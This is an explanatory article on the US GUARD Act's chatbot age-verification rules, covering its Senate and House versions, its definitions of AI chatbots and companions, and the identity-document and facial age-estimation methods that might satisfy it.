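# Age verification for AI chatbot users under the GUARD Act

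## The bill, its versions and where it stands

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, S. 3062, is a United States Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from using AI companions. These are chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship or emotional exchange with the user, for instance by playing a character or professing affection. Providers, meaning anyone who offers such a chatbot to the public, would have to verify that each user is an adult, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, and it is now waiting for a vote of the full Senate.

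Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, leads the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Besides age checks, the bill would require providers of all AI chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is a machine and not a licensed professional. The term "AI chatbot" covers most software that accepts open-ended input and composes its own answers. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by fines, to offer chatbots that expose minors to sexual material or push them towards suicide or violence.

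Three versions of the GUARD Act are in circulation, two in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives, and they differ on who has to prove their age.

| | Introduced text | Reported text | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number and date | S. 3062, 28 October 2025 | S. 3062, 11 May 2026 | H.R. 8623, 30 April 2026 |
| Who needs an account and an age check | Every user of an AI chatbot | Users of AI companions | Every user of an AI chatbot |
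| What minors may not use | AI companions | AI companions | AI companions |
| Last known step | Committee voted to replace it | On the Senate calendar | Sent to two House committees |

### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025 the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, held a hearing on chatbots and children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) lists five witnesses, three of them parents. Two of the three had lost a child, though the panel is usually described as "bereaved parents". Megan Garcia blamed Character.AI chatbots for the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14. Raine (2025) attributes the death of his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16, to months of conversation with ChatGPT. The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her son is alive, but he was living in a residential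 treatment centre after a period of self-harm that she also blamed on Character.AI.

No company testified. Hawley said that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or to send someone.

Age checks were one of several remedies raised that day, and not the most prominent. *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the witnesses wanted safety testing and "potentially" age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age or age range. In her opening statement, Doe called for testing before release, certification by outsiders, and the right to sue in open court. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used his to promote a different bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI companies. Still, Doe's account helps explain why a legislator might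 want to make providers responsible for keeping minors out. She had set parental controls and screen time limits, and her son had no social media accounts. He still used the app, which was rated 12 and over in Apple's store, and none of these measures alerted her to what the chatbot was writing.

Hawley has since said the bill came from a conversation with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, "after a hearing on this subject". The remark appears in the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). He did not name the hearing, but it was probably the September one, since Britt attended it and the bill followed six weeks later.

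### From introduction to the Senate calendar

Hawley introduced the bill on 28 October 2025 with Blumenthal, Britt and three more Democrats: Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Section 5 of the introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), would have required providers to make every user of any AI chatbot open an account. New users would have had to prove their age when they signed up. Providers would have had to freeze all existing accounts on the day the law took effect, each until its owner proved their age.

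The introduced bill would have made providers check every user's age, but section 6 required them to bar minors only from AI companions. A 16-year-old who had completed the check could still have used an ordinary chatbot for homework. The committee later removed this mismatch.

The committee took up the bill on 30 April 2026. Members adopted an amendment from Hawley by unanimous consent, then voted to send the bill on "in the nature of a substitute". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records a 22–0 roll-call vote in which every member took part, some by proxy. At the same meeting, the committee split 12–10 over three of the president's judicial nominees.

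Much of the later confusion about the bill comes from how a substitute amendment works. An ordinary amendment changes particular words or sections of a bill. A substitute amendment strikes out everything after the opening formula ("Be it enacted...") and inserts a complete new text. The bill keeps its number, its original date of introduction and usually its name, so it looks like the same bill. The committee's substitute is only a recommendation. The full Senate would have to adopt it when taking up the bill, and could amend it further.

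Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, formally reported the bill to the Senate on 11 May 2026. By then it had 20 sponsors, thirteen Democrats and seven Republicans. The main change in the reported text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), is to section 5, which had required accounts and age checks for anyone using "an artificial intelligence chatbot" and now requires them for anyone using "an AI companion". The freeze on existing accounts now also applies only to companions. The committee rewrote the bill's opening findings to describe the dangers of companions rather than chatbots, so the narrowing was clearly deliberate. The disclosures and the criminal provisions still cover all kinds of chatbots.

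Under the text the committee reported, someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters or fix code would not have to prove their age unless the product counts as a companion. The committee also rewrote the definition of a companion, and it is not obvious whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT meets it.

Grassley reported the bill "without written report", according to the list of official actions in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act*, a page on a legislative tracking site. Committees often attach a report that goes through a bill section by section and gives the reasons for it. Without one, anyone who wants to know why the scope changed, or what the members took the new definition to cover, has to work from the two texts.

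### How "ID or a face scan for every user" arose

Press reports often say that the GUARD Act would make everyone who uses a chatbot show an ID or submit to a face scan. The claim that it covers everyone most likely comes from section 5 of the introduced text, and it describes that section fairly. The mention of ID also has a basis in that text, which gave government-issued identification as its only concrete example of an acceptable check but allowed any other "commercially reasonable" method that worked reliably.

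Face scans appear in neither Senate text. Reporters presumably added them based on what age-checking companies already sell. Document-based verification establishes age from an identity document or a record derived from one. Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from an image of their face, without identifying them. Age inference estimates age from behaviour or account data, such as what a user writes and when. A provider looking for a commercially reasonable alternative to ID would look first at facial age estimation and age inference, and of these two, people notice the face scan.

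The bill as introduced included a clause requiring each provider to put every user through every age check it used. Read literally, the clause would have required a provider that wanted to offer most people a face scan, and ask for ID only in doubtful cases, to demand both from everyone. The committee dropped this clause.

The claim was roughly right in October 2025, but it became wrong as a description of the Senate bill on 30 April 2026. It persists partly because of how the bill is titled and printed. The committee did not change the official long title, which still refers to requiring "artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures". The printed version of the reported bill shows all of the old text, struck through, before the new text, so a reader who starts at the top sees the abandoned section 5 first. In plain-text copies, only a tag on each passage shows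 that it was deleted.

Some automated accounts of the bill are out of date or mix its versions. Bill Sponsor's overview, which software generated from the introduced text, appears on the same page as the record of that text's replacement. Nearly four weeks after the committee vote, a news item by Machine Herald (2026), a site whose articles a language model writes, said the bill would require age verification "across AI chatbot platforms", with penalties of up to $250,000. No version of the bill combines the two, because the scope comes from the introduced text, which had penalties of up to $100,000, and the $250,000 figure comes from the reported text.

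The sponsors could have cleared this up on the day of the vote but did not. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) lists the ban on companions for minors, the disclosures and the criminal penalties, but omits age verification, as does the summary from Britt's office. A journalist relying on either release would not have learned who must prove their age, or that this had just changed.

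### The House bill

Another reason not to rule out the broad version is the House companion bill, which Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced on the day of the Senate committee vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) has the same scope as Hawley's bill of October 2025, which the Senate committee discarded that day, and uses the same wording for its definitions and providers' duties. Section 5 requires an account and an age check from each person who uses an AI chatbot. The bill also keeps the original definition of an AI companion and the clause about putting every user through every check.

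Both chambers of Congress must pass identical text before a bill can become law. If the House passed Moore and Foushee's bill as it stands and the Senate passed the reported text, they would have to settle whether every chatbot user must prove their age or only users of AI companions. The House bill went to the Judiciary and Energy and Commerce Committees, and there is no sign that either has acted on it.

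Other bills are also called the GUARD Act and are easy to confuse with the chatbot bill. One is H.R. 2978, which FastDemocracy's *GUARD Act* shows a House committee approving by 52–0 on 13 May 2026, two days after Grassley reported Hawley's chatbot bill. Britt also has a separate GUARD Act, S. 2544, which wtfvote.us, another tracking site, lists as No. 317 on the Senate calendar, where the chatbot bill is No. 406.

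### Prospects before January 2027

A place on the calendar makes a bill eligible for debate but does not set a date. The majority leader largely controls what reaches the floor and can leave a bill on the calendar indefinitely. Britt's office announced in April that the GUARD Act was heading "to the floor for a vote". A later status record, wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*, still lists the calendar placement of 11 May as the latest action. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a floor vote, a newer text or a merger into a larger package.

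Other child-safety measures have moved further in the meantime. The House passed a package of them on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-running bill that Blumenthal also sponsors, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, some of them dealing with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described them as on course to clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless". Either chamber could still add all or part of the GUARD Act to a compromise, but the House and Senate must first settle their own disagreement.

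The annual defence policy bill is the most likely vehicle for any legislation in the closing weeks. Congress passes it nearly every year, so members try to attach unrelated measures to it. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that Hawley and Durbin had got one of their joint bills into a manager's amendment, a bundle of changes assembled by the senators steering the defence bill. Their joint bill would widen the right of abuse victims to sue online platforms. The report does not mention the GUARD Act, a notable omission given that Hawley leads both efforts and had one obvious chance to get something through. Senate passage alone would not be enough. A bill on AI-generated intimate images passed the Senate in January 2026, and the House had still not taken it up ten months later (Mollenkamp, 2026).

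The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, even if a committee has approved it. Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would have a new number and would have to go through committee again, without Durbin, who retires in January. Even if Congress passed the bill in the remaining weeks, the age checks would not take effect until June 2027 at the earliest, because both Senate texts set the effective date at 180 days after enactment.

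## Which AI systems are chatbots and which are AI companions

The reported text requires age checks only for AI companions, and only an "AI chatbot" can be an AI companion. The number of people who would have to prove their age therefore depends on how the bill defines the two terms.

### What counts as an AI chatbot

The U.S. Senate's reported text defines a chatbot as an online service or software whose responses are "not fully predetermined". It must also accept open-ended input, in ordinary language or a mix of media such as speech and images, and adapt its output to that input. The introduced text and the House bill have slightly different wording but the same meaning.

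The phrase about predetermined responses excludes an older kind of chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes rules-based programs that match a user's words to stored answers. Companies still use them for phone menus and booking appointments. These programs fall outside the bill however personal the conversation becomes, because their developers wrote every answer in advance. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, is slightly harder to classify because it followed a script but reused the user's own words in its replies.

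Almost any product built on a large language model will meet the basic definition, so whether the bill covers a product will often depend on the exception. The exception applies only to software whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and which is also "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". The bill does not define "contextualized replies", which presumably means answers tied to the tool's setting, such as a customer's order or the page a reader has open. But the basic definition already requires "context-responsive" output, so the first condition does little to separate exempt products from covered ones. Exemption will usually depend on whether the product can respond on topics outside a narrow purpose.

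The exception applies only to bots that are "unable" to answer off-topic questions, which is a strict standard. Many customer-service bots are general language models instructed to discuss only the company's products, but a persistent user can sometimes get one to write a poem. Read literally, the exception would not cover such a bot, because its instructions don't make off-topic answers impossible. A court might read the word less strictly and consider how the bot is ordinarily used. A provider that wanted certainty would have to block off-topic answers reliably.

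### Two definitions of an AI companion

The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Most modern chatbots give adaptive, human-like responses, so in most cases the classification would have depended on what the developer designed the chatbot to do. A court can investigate this through marketing, internal documents and training methods. But "facilitate" is easy to satisfy, and "interpersonal interaction" could mean almost any friendly exchange. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, gave the example of a homework helper that replies "good question" before explaining a problem.

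The reported text drops the word "designed" and looks at how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot must act in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user, and it must do at least one of the following:

- show "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" towards the user;
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
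- keep a "persistent identity, persona, or character" and also present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

It is unclear whether "sustained" modifies only "interpersonal relationship" or also "emotional interaction". On the first reading, one sympathetic conversation could count as a simulated emotional interaction. On the second, the exchange has to go on for some time. Courts often apply an adjective at the start of a list to the whole list, which favours the second, narrower reading, but this is only a presumption.

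The committee's amendment narrowed the group of users who need an age check, but by changing the test from design to behaviour, it also widened the definition of a companion in one respect. Under the introduced text, a provider could have argued that it built its product for work and study, however people used it. That argument carries little weight under the reported text, and a user who confides in the chatbot helps make it a companion under the definition.

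The CHAT Act, a House bill that the Congressional Research Service compares with the GUARD Act, covers only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapy. It also excludes customer-service bots, chatbots in video games and stand-alone smart speakers. The reported text of the GUARD Act is broader, with no primary-purpose test and none of those exclusions.

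### Eight systems under both texts

No court or agency has applied either definition, so the classifications in this table are interpretations of the wording, and several depend on how the provider builds the product. The House bill would lead to the same classifications as the introduced text.

| System | Introduced text | Reported text | Words that decide the result under the reported text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
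| AI search summary | Age check; probably not a companion | No age check | No simulated "relationship or emotional interaction" |
| Homework tutor | Age check unless exempt; arguably a companion | No age check, unless it plays a character who befriends the pupil | "sustained interpersonal relationship"; "fictional character" |
| Customer-service bot | Age check unless exempt; arguably a companion | Very probably no age check | "narrow specified purpose"; failing that, "sustained" |
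| Character.AI persona | Companion | Companion | "persistent identity, persona, or character"; "fictional character" |
| Game character | Age check if it can talk freely; a companion if designed as a friend | Companion if it talks freely and befriends the player over time | "sustained interpersonal relationship" |
| Talking toy | Companion if it composes its own speech | Companion if it composes its own speech and acts as a friend | "not fully predetermined"; "affection or attachment" |
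| Coding assistant | Age check unless exempt; not a companion | No age check | No simulated "relationship or emotional interaction" |
| General assistant with memory, to which a user confides grief | Age check; companion status open to dispute | Probably a companion | "emotional disclosures from the user" |

The amendment most clearly changes how the bill treats search and coding tools. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* lists schoolwork tools, customer support and AI-powered search among the products that would need age checks. That was a reasonable account of the introduced text, except for tools narrow enough to qualify for the exception. Under the reported text, an AI search summary would qualify as a companion only if it had a very unusual design.

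Character.AI lets users talk to customisable characters. A persona that keeps its name and history and chats as a friend or partner closely fits the definition of an AI companion. It would still fit if it told users they were talking to software, because a chatbot can disclose this and still present itself as a fictional character.

Video game characters are harder to classify. An AI-generated shopkeeper who can discuss only swords and prices may fall within the exception. Another character might travel with the player for sixty hours, remember what they did together and talk about anything. That character would have a persistent persona and be plainly fictional, so the remaining issue is whether it simulates a relationship. Many studios would advertise that it does. A studio could avoid the problem by scripting the dialogue instead of generating it with AI.

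A doll that plays recorded phrases is not a chatbot, but one that composes its own speech, has a name and tells a child that it loves her is very likely an AI companion, in which case the bill would bar the child from using it. This would be true even if an adult bought the doll, because the age check applies to the user, and parents could not consent on the child's behalf. EFF raises a similar case, in which a parent deployed in the military sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a young child.

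### Whether general assistants are companions

How the law would affect most people depends on the last row of the table. The Congressional Research Service cites survey findings that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and that most of their interactions are with general-purpose products. If general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are companions, most chatbot users would need to prove their age, and the press claim about "every user" would be nearly right, though for a different reason.

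Suppose a user tells an assistant that her mother has died. The assistant says it is sorry and asks what her mother was like. A week later, using its stored memory, it asks how the funeral went. The user has made an emotional disclosure and the assistant has engaged with it. Because it returned to the subject, the interaction looks sustained. The assistant has not professed affection or played a character, but any one of the listed behaviours is enough.

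A provider could argue that condolences from software are ordinary courtesy, like a bank clerk's condolences to a customer, and don't simulate a relationship. That argument is convincing for a single polite sentence, but less so for an assistant that uses memory to keep returning to the subject for weeks.

People do use general assistants in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, these assistants converse in a human tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and often do not avoid emotional or intimate subjects. OpenAI has written that people rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions that include life advice, coaching, and support". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they did not design their chatbots for emotional support, which would have helped them under the bill as introduced. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that companies can sell a product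 as general-purpose but design it to sustain companion-like relationships. Its examples include GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

The committee's amendment replaced "chatbot" with "companion" in the age-check provisions. This change would exempt search summaries, coding tools and most tutors from the age checks even if general assistants such as ChatGPT remained covered. That weakens the best argument for leaving general assistants out, which is that courts are reluctant to read an amendment in a way that makes it pointless.

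The sponsors' statements do not settle which chatbots count as AI companions. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Hawley called the bill "targeted" and "tailored" at the committee meeting. He also called its approach "very modest", said that the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader", and stressed that providers could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that he described the danger as chatbots designed to replicate human interactions, which is closer to the old definition than to the one his amendment introduced. The Office of Senator Hawley restates the definition, describing the target as companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions", but does not say whether ChatGPT meets it.

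His co-sponsors are not much clearer. *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, says the disclosure duties apply to AI companions, but the reported text applies them to all chatbots. In the House, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Representative Foushee's office, presents companions as the target, although the House bill would require age checks for everyone who uses a chatbot.

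The bill's history suggests that general assistants should count as AI companions. Matthew Raine, one of the three parents at the September 2025 hearing, blamed his son's death on ChatGPT. If general assistants are not companions, the age checks would not apply to ChatGPT, even though this was one of the cases that prompted the legislation. The offence of soliciting minors to kill themselves would still apply, since it covers all chatbots, but the lack of age checks would be a surprising gap that a senator would probably not defend. An assistant that remembers its users and responds warmly when they confide in it is probably a companion, at least for the users who confide in it.

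### Whether a product can be a companion for only some users

The definition refers throughout to "the user", so one could apply it to each user separately. ChatGPT would then be an AI companion for the grieving daughter but not for her brother, who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

The number of people who would need age checks depends heavily on whether the definition applies person by person or product by product. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 survey in which one in ten adults used AI chatbots for emotional support or advice and one in 25 used them for companionship. Since about half of adults use chatbots, these groups are roughly a fifth and a twelfth of users. Approximately these people would need age checks under a person-by-person definition, but under a product-by-product definition their conversations could lead to checks for all other users too.

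The timing of the age check favours the broader reading. The reported text requires a provider to verify new users when they open an account to use a companion. The provider cannot know then which users will later talk about something emotional, such as a divorce. To check only those users, it would have to monitor conversations for emotional disclosures and interrupt them to ask for proof of age. A provider that accepted that its assistant was sometimes a companion would find it simpler to check everyone.

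A provider could also divide its product, putting the age check at the entrance to a companion mode and leaving the ordinary assistant open. xAI, for example, offers paying subscribers a companion mode in its general assistant, Grok, with animated characters, one of which Public Citizen describes as a sexualised anime girl. No clause settles whether a mode counts as a separate chatbot, but the definition covers any "software application", a term that is probably broad enough to include one. The ordinary assistant would still have to fall outside the definition on its own.

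Changing a chatbot's tone would help keep it from being classed as an AI companion, but would not be enough on its own. A company can train a model to stop professing affection and can remove named characters. Few general assistants present themselves as sentient, and the bill would require each one to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is an AI. The term "social entity" worries providers more because nobody has defined it, so an assistant with a name, a steady personality and a friendly manner might count.

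Emotional disclosures are difficult for the provider because the user makes them and the provider controls only the response. The provider could have the assistant decline such conversations, or give a helpline number and change the subject, and then argue that the assistant had not "engaged". Users in distress would then get a colder answer.

A chatbot with its memory removed could still count as an AI companion, because the reported definition does not mention memory. Without memory, a relationship across several weeks is harder to show, but a single conversation can last for hours. If "sustained" does not apply to emotional interaction, even a short conversation could be enough.

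Unlike the GUARD Act, California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots and children, covered a system only if it did all three things in its definition, which were to retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters (reproduced by Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, 2025). A provider could have avoided the bill by dropping any one of these, most easily the unprompted questions. Under the GUARD Act, a system that drops one listed behaviour can still be covered because of another. This makes evasion harder, but it also brings in more products that nobody would call companions.

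### Workplace tools, developer access and downloadable models

The introduced text applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to individuals in the United States, which would have included an employer that gave its staff an AI assistant. The reported text is narrower. It applies to a person who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers", but it defines neither "publicly" nor "end consumers".

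An assistant that a company licenses for its employees is almost certainly outside the reported text, since the public cannot sign up and the employees are not acting as consumers. The same reasoning may cover a tutor that a school district buys for its pupils. The Congressional Research Service notes that Woebot, a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, is now available only through a health-care provider, an employer or another partner. Even if such a product met the definition of a companion, its provider could argue that it was not publicly available, regardless of how vulnerable its users were.

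Through developer access, an AI company sells other businesses the use of its model via a programming interface. The developer is not normally an end consumer. If a small firm builds a virtual boyfriend on a larger company's model, the small firm would have to check ages because it offers the companion to the public. The larger company would be responsible for its own consumer products. Hobbyists can often open a developer account with a credit card and chat with the model directly, which makes the distinction between developers and consumers less clear.

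The GUARD Act is a poor fit for downloadable models. A file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, does nothing until someone runs it with other software, so the file alone probably does not count as a "software application". A ready-made chat program that anyone can install is much more likely to qualify. But the account rules are written for providers that can see who is using the product and shut them out, and someone who publishes a program that runs offline has no accounts to freeze.

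The Attorney General could clarify some of these points, because the reported text allows regulations to carry out the age-check provisions. It also forbids any regulation that imposes a requirement the Act does not expressly authorise, so a rule might be able to explain "end consumers" but could not extend the duties to employers.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation before and after the amendment

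EFF criticized both definitions soon after Hawley introduced the bill. It argued that the chatbot definition could cover Google's search summaries and research tools such as Perplexity, and that the companion definition would "easily sweep in" ChatGPT. It noted that people were already filing lawsuits alleging that conversational AI manipulates users' emotions, and argued that the same allegation could be enough to make a product a companion. In a post the week of the committee vote, EFF warned that teenagers could lose access to algebra help and customer-service chats.

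EFF was right about how widely the introduced text would have required age checks. Its warning that minors would lose access to ordinary chatbots was a prediction that companies would block minors from those as well as AI companions rather than risk a penalty.

After the vote, EFF no longer used search engines as its main example and acknowledged that the committee had dealt with some of its broadest concerns. It still called the companion definition "unclear at the margins". It argued that the wording about emotional disclosures might cover a customer-service bot that recognises frustration and responds with sympathy.

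The late-parcel example is fairly weak because the complaint is barely an emotional disclosure, the exchange is short, and many bots that handle such complaints will qualify for the narrow-purpose exception. General assistants illustrate the same problem much better, and far more people use them.

### Lobbying over similar definitions in the states

Companies and their trade associations have been fighting over this kind of wording in state legislatures. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. The industry often argues that a definition meant for companions will also cover other chatbots.

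In California, the trade association CCIA and the industry group Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, campaigned against AB 1064. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes the Chamber's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, as writing that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool" outside the bill's definition. He also warned that the bill would discourage companies from building educational tools for children. His claim about the definition was exaggerated, judging by the wording that WaTech reproduces. To be covered, a system had to meet every criterion, including asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, which a coding assistant does not normally do.

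CCIA objected to the bill on enforcement grounds. Its representative called the standards "subjective", citing a restriction on companions that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. The Disruptive Competition Project's *The Hidden Costs and Data Vulnerabilities of the GUARD Act*, published on a blog CCIA runs, makes a similar point about the federal bill, arguing that the tone of a chatbot's responses is difficult to classify objectively. That is a fair criticism of a test based on affection and attachment. The post also suggests that the definitions could reach blogs with comment sections, which is wrong under every version, because a comment section does not generate responses.

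Some groups have asked for different wording instead of opposing a definition outright. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Broadband & Video Association objected to a bill about chatbot users in crisis. The association argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, taken from existing California law, was too broad, and recommended New York's. In March 2026 BSA (2026), which represents makers of business software, objected to the "broad scope" of another state chatbot bill, SB 827. The words "to end consumers" in the reported GUARD Act would address much of that kind of concern, although there is no sign that BSA asked for them.

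A related dispute concerns when a provider must treat a user as a child. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares chatbot bills in several states and finds that Hawaii's disclosure duties for minors depend on "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Arizona's version covers only account holders who are minors. Some safety advocates call this a loophole, because a company could suspect that a user is 14 and do nothing as long as the user had no account or had never stated their age. The GUARD Act closes that loophole by requiring providers to determine users' ages, but only for products that meet its definition of an AI companion, which gives companies a reason to dispute the definition's wording.

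These state disputes would continue even if Congress passed the bill. The reported text preserves any state law that is at least as protective of chatbot users, so a general assistant that fell outside the federal definition could still count as a companion under California law.

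## Which methods would count as reasonable age verification

Both Senate texts would require anyone who offers an AI companion to put users through a "reasonable age verification process", which is the full procedure for classing a user as an adult or a minor. The process uses one or more "reasonable age verification measures", which are individual methods such as checking a driving licence. The two texts differ in the standards they set for these measures and in their rules on combining them.

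### The legal test in each text

The bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate requires a method to be "authenticated to relate to a user", which presumably means the proof must belong to the person signing up. Any method other than government-issued ID must be able to "reliably and accurately" determine whether the user is an adult and keep minors from accessing AI companions.

The U.S. Senate's reported text defines a measure as a method that can determine "with reasonable certainty" whether the user is an adult, either alone or together with other measures. It gives five examples:

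- (A) a verified form of identification;
- (B) age information from the user's account at a financial institution, "such as a credit card";
- (C) age information from the user's operating-system account on a computer or phone;
- (D) age information from the user's app-store account;
- (E) "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult".

In examples (B), (C) and (D), the age information must come from a verified form of identification that the bank, operating-system provider or store has received. The reported text defines "verified form of identification" as a government-issued ID that can show the person is an adult, or another form of identification "corroborated by authentic documentation" that can show this with reasonable certainty. The second category might cover a college ID card backed by a birth certificate, but the bill gives no example.

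Neither text specifies a required accuracy rate. American courts apply "reasonable certainty" in contract cases, where a business claiming lost profits must offer more than speculation but need not prove an exact amount. By analogy, a provider could make some mistakes and still comply. The introduced text's "reliably and accurately" sounds stricter, but a court would probably have tolerated some errors under that wording too, since every method makes some.

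The reported text also drops the introduced text's requirement that providers request "age data" and verify the user's age. It requires them only to verify that the user is an adult, so a method that returns only yes or no would be enough, and the provider would never have to learn a birth date.

Vague standards are common in age verification laws. Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) counts 25 states with some form of age verification law, most of which require only that the technology be "commercially reasonable". Julie Dawson of Yoti, a British company that sells facial age estimation, told the reporter that regulators should set parameters for each method. New York has proposed rules that would set minimum accuracy rates under one of its laws. The Attorney General might try something similar under the GUARD Act, within the limits on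 the Attorney General's power to make regulations.

### Why a face estimate could come first

A provider that wants to inconvenience as few adults as possible will usually start with a quick check and keep the slower one for doubtful cases. For example, it might use software to estimate users' ages from their faces and require stronger proof, such as an ID, from anyone who appears to be under 25. This threshold, set above the legal limit, is called a challenge age. A user estimated to be 41 would get in within seconds, while one estimated to be 22 would have to show an ID. Most adults would never have to produce a document, and the provider would not have to rely on the software to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

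A clause in the introduced text would have required providers to put every user through every check. This would have made the arrangement pointless, because the 41-year-old would have needed an ID as well. It would also have prevented providers from offering a choice. A provider that accepted either a driving licence or a bank record would have had to demand both, so an adult without a licence could not have used a bank record instead. The drafters probably wanted to stop companies from letting some users through on a weak check, but the clause would have pushed most providers towards a single method, probably ID.

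The reported text drops the clause and lets measures work "in conjunction with" each other. A face estimate can still count as a measure when it is inconclusive for a borderline user, because the ID establishes that user's age. For a user who is clearly well over 18, the estimate may be enough on its own, since a process needs only "1 or more" measures. The provider must still be reasonably certain about each person it admits, so it could not set the challenge age at 18 and ignore the software's margin of error.

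### Identity documents and the two kinds of face scan

Document-based verification usually begins with a photograph of a driving licence, passport or military ID. Software reads the printed details, or a phone reads the chip, and the system checks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. A "liveness" test checks that the camera is filming a live person rather than a picture or an AI-generated video. Corby (2026), who represents the Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, notes that the check can run entirely on the user's device.

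ChatGPT users can already verify their age this way through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the ID must show the user's full name, birth date and face, but users may cover identity numbers before uploading it. Persona reads the birth date and compares the selfie with the ID photo. OpenAI can receive the birth date, but not the document or the selfie.

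A government ID fits example (A) in the reported text and was the model method in the introduced text, so it is legally the safest method. The main doubt is whether the document belongs to the person holding it. A daughter can photograph her father's licence, and the licence will correctly show that "the person identified" is an adult. Neither text mentions a selfie match, but under the reported text a measure has to determine whether the *user* is an adult, and under the introduced text it had to be "authenticated to relate to" the user. A provider that accepted only a photo of a licence would have a weak defence under either wording. The help page for OpenAI's current system nonetheless tells people who cannot take a selfie that they can use a government ID.

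Press reports about "face scans" tend to conflate selfie matching and facial age estimation, which use the same camera. In a selfie match, software compares the user's face with the photo on an identity document to decide whether they show the same person. The age comes from the document, so the system necessarily handles the user's identity. Facial age estimation uses software to estimate age from a single face, without a document.

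Matching a face to an ID and estimating age from a face are easy to confuse because one company may offer both through the same screen. Persona may ask a ChatGPT user for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it receives both, it can match the face to the document. A selfie alone can't be matched to a document, and OpenAI says it receives either a birth date or "an age prediction", so the selfie-only check presumably estimates age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* calls the selfie check "biometric age verification", which could describe either method.

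### Whether facial age estimation qualifies

To estimate an age, the software first confirms that a live face is in front of the camera. It then converts the image into measurements, compares them with patterns learned from faces of known age, and produces an estimated age or age range. The provider, or the company it hires, checks the result against the challenge age, and the provider needs to know only whether the user passed. Corby says that the measurements are too few to identify anyone, that the vendor never stores the image, and that the calculation can run on the user's device. These are a trade body's assurances about its members' practices, and the method itself does not guarantee any of them.

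Under the reported text, facial age estimation would have to qualify under (E) because it fits none of the other examples. There are two objections to this.

An opponent could argue that (E) covers only other ways of relying on identity documents, which would exclude face estimates. Courts sometimes read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it, and examples (A) to (D) all rely on an identity document that somebody has checked. I don't expect this argument to succeed, because the drafters wrote the document condition into (B), (C) and (D) separately and left it out of (E).

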